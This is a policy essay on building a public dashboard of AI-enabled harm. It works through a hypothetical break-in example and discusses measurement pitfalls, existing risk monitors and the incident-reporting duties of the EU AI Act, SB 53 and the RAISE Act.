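Suppose a government publishes such a dashboard for break-ins at small firms that let employees log in from home. The middle column below shows a quarter in which damage falls and capability rises. The last column shows the same quarter with fewer attempts.

| | Last quarter | This quarter | This quarter, with fewer attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: test break-ins the best model completes | 40% | 60% | 60% |
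| Access: test break-ins the best downloadable model completes | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Attempts | 40,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Exposure: firms that attackers can reach | 100,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Defence: staged attacks stopped | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Realized damage: successful break-ins | 1,200 | 900 | 450 |
| Reporting coverage | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle column, break-ins fall by 25% even though attempts rise by 50%, because only 1.5% of attempts succeed instead of 3%. The staged attacks suggest that better defences explain the lower success rate, since these attacks use the same methods each quarter and half as many now get through. So the fall in damage is real and due to the defences, but firms now depend on them more than they did. If the defences lapsed and 3% of attempts succeeded again, there would be 1,800 break-ins, 50% more than last quarter.

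This quarter's classification on the grid depends on the denominator. Dividing break-ins by attempts puts it under "mitigating", because attempts rose and harm per attempt fell. Dividing by the number of reachable firms puts it under "receding", because there are fewer such firms and the share of them that suffered a break-in fell from 1.2% to 1.125%. A minister who saw only the "receding" result might cut the budget for the programme that was holding break-ins down.

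The last column is better news, because even if the defence lapsed, 3% of 30,000 attempts would succeed, causing 900 break-ins, 25% fewer than last quarter. Attackers seem to have lost interest in small firms, at least for now. An analyst should check whether attempts have risen against other targets, such as schools, and whether attackers have simply become harder to notice. The capability row still matters, because if attackers came back with better tools that doubled their chance of success against unprotected firms, a lapse would cause 1,800 break-ins even with the lower number of attempts.

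A fall in attempts would be much less comforting if damage had stayed at 900. Attackers would still have succeeded in 3% of attempts, despite defences that stop more of the old methods. The remaining attackers probably would have had better tools, chosen their targets more carefully, or been the more skilful ones all along.

Each reading also depends on reporting coverage. The government would estimate the 1,200 and 900 break-ins by doubling the 600 and 450 reports it received, because surveys suggest that half of victims report. If coverage had fallen to 37.5%, the 450 reports would mean 1,200 break-ins and no improvement. A survey that could reveal this might not come out for another year, so the dashboard should show how low coverage would have to be for break-ins not to have fallen.

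### Recording attacks that fail

The attempts row is important in that example, but it is among the hardest to fill because most organisations have no reason to report an attack that did no damage. In Verizon's figures for large financial companies, for example, breaches made up 87% of recorded incidents in one year and 96% in the next, but it is very unlikely that nearly every attack on a big bank succeeds. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that companies deal with unsuccessful attacks internally and mostly wait until they have lost data to call in the investigators who supply Verizon's figures.

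Aviation does better because investigators examine every reported incident, and manufacturers and airlines use the findings to change designs and procedures. Mengesha and colleagues attribute this to conditions that AI lacks: a known number of aircraft, operators whom regulators can identify, and incentives for voluntary reports on top of the mandatory ones. Near misses in aviation also have a natural unit, an occasion when two aircraft came too close, whereas a fraudulent email sent to 100,000 people could count as one attempt or 100,000.

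A fixed group of targets would avoid some of these difficulties. If the same 500 firms and the same decoy computers recorded attacks under one set of rules, the trend would be informative even if the level were wrong. Staged attacks could also be used to estimate the share of attacks that the firms miss. Suppose testers secretly launch 200 harmless attacks and the firms record 120, or 60%. If the firms also record 3,000 real attacks, the true number is probably about 5,000. This estimate assumes that real attacks are as noticeable as staged ones. That is doubtful for the most skilled attackers, whose attacks would still be undercounted.

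AI developers can see some attempts before the victims do, because attackers ask their models for help. Guru and colleagues analyzed misuse of Anthropic's models and shared part of their analysis with Verizon. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the resulting data covered 793 confirmed attackers between March 2025 and February 2026, and the median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques. These records include preparation for attacks that may never have happened. But developers can't see what attackers do after switching to an open-weight model on a private computer, so the number of known attackers could fall just as the best tools became harder to monitor.

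### Objections to such a dashboard

Officials may reasonably ask for a single index, since one number is easier to put in a headline than seven rows. But the choice of weights can decide whether that index rises or falls. In the invented quarter, capability rose by 50% and damage fell by 25%. An index that weights them equally rises by 12.5%, while one that gives damage three times the weight of capability falls by about 6%. Neither weighting is wrong. People who disagree about the weights are disagreeing about how long the defences will hold, and readers can't see that disagreement in the index.

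Concordia AI, which runs a monitoring platform in China, publishes a Risk Index beside separate capability and safety scores. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index recorded for cyber offence rose by 31% in a year. This running record can never fall, but over the same period the index for several model families, including DeepSeek and Qwen, rose and then declined. The separate scores are more useful because they show that models trained to reason step by step were far more capable than others but about equally safe, which points to a particular gap in safety work.

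Capability rows can also cause false alarms. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) compares research on deepfakes with the harm they have done, and argues that researchers built detectors for a threat that did not arrive. Much of the harm came in other forms. In August 2024, deepfakes involving pupils at more than 500 South Korean schools came to light. There were thousands of victims, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. People shared the images mainly in encrypted chat groups. The tools were good enough for many kinds of abuse, and capability alone could not show which kinds would spread.

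This is a good argument against acting on the capability row alone, but a weaker one against publishing it, since people who ignored the row would have had less warning of the harms that did arrive. One remedy is to state in advance what would count as a false alarm. For example, if access and scores on a capability test both rise but attempts, damage and the harm rate among undefended targets stay level for two years, the publisher should stop treating that test as a sign of danger.

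Companies and agencies will also try to improve the published numbers, sometimes without improving anything else. A bank can count every blocked login as a prevented fraud. A developer can lower its capability score by testing a model with a small budget or poor tools. A security team can meet a patching target by installing the easiest patches first. Secret test tasks, random audits and fixed definitions would make this harder. Showing the rows together would also help, because a bank would have to explain why its customers' losses grew while it claimed to stop more fraud.

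Private companies hold much of the data, and this objection has no easy answer. Mengesha and colleagues could cite the number of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning, more than 1.2 million in a given week, only because OpenAI chose to publish it in October 2025. Their April version based its figure for how many people use chatbots for emotional support on surveys about using ChatGPT for entertainment or learning. A company can stop publishing a figure once it becomes embarrassing, and a dashboard built on voluntary disclosure would then lose a row just when it was needed. A public body could at least keep the row, mark the figure as missing, and give the date of the last known one.

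### Rows that existing reports already fill

Most published monitors cover one or two of these rows. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* covers recorded damage. It shows that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents, but it does not measure how many people use such systems. AISI's trends report covers capability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on their safety practices. This is closest to the defence row, although a company's policies do not show how many attacks its safeguards stop.

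The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, has a much broader scope, but it came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An annual review can explain the evidence behind each row of the dashboard, but it can't keep the rows current when capabilities change so much between editions.

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, should connect the dashboard's rows. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for paired indicators, one for the level of risk and one for the control it should trigger. For example, a framework might require a certain strength of safeguard for any model that reaches a certain hacking score. The 12 developers assessed had a median score of 17% for analysing and evaluating risk, and a developer that combined the best practices of all 12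 would have scored only 39%. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more capable. These scores are a year old and are based on what the companies wrote down, so some may do more in practice.

In an opinion piece for ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, Ali Nouman argues that security dashboards at ordinary companies look reassuring because they track activity, such as patches installed, while employees adopt AI tools that nobody has listed. Nouman offers no data on how common this is. But one replacement Nouman suggests, the percentage of a company's AI use that the company can see, is a sensible measure of coverage, and a company could start recording it without waiting for a regulator.

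### What reporting laws will add

Laws could fill some of the gaps, though those passed so far will mostly supply a small number of serious cases. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but companies that only deploy those models don't have to. Nobody has to combine or publish the reports.

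The EU has also delayed the obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, under an amendment summarised in the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter, but it concerns the systems that those sections regulate, so it may produce few reports before that date. The amendment should reduce fragmentation a little because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports.

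Whether an incident must be reported under the EU AI Act can depend partly on luck. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future ones may not be. Regulators can also ask companies for information directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions may reveal a lot about a single event, but they don't produce data that can be tracked over time.

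California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws apply to only a handful of leading developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires the reports to be made public. A report of a stolen model would be valuable for the access row.

| Row | What the three laws are likely to supply |
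|---|---|
| Capability | Little, except what an investigation reveals |
| Access | Some security breaches at leading developers |
| Attempts | Very few, since most failed attacks fall outside the duties |
| Exposure | No regular figures for users, conversations or automated decisions |
| Defence | Occasional evidence of safeguards that failed |
| Realized damage | Some of the most serious cases |
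| Reporting coverage | No estimate of what goes unreported |

Santoro made a similar point about denominators in April, writing that no reporting scheme then under way had solved the problem. A regulator could partly solve it by asking each large developer to report a few totals every quarter, using fixed definitions. These could include active users, accounts closed for attempted fraud or hacking, and requests blocked. Developers already need much of this information to run their safeguards.

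New reporting duties will also make incident counts harder to compare over time. Reports will probably jump when a law takes effect, whether or not harm has increased, and may then decline as lawyers learn which events fall below the reporting threshold. Suppose that 40 serious incidents occur every year and that developers report 10% of them before a law, 80% in its first year and 60% in its third. The official count would rise from 4 to 32, then fall to 24. Without an independent check on how many incidents went unreported, people could easily mistake that 25% fall for evidence that the law had reduced harm.
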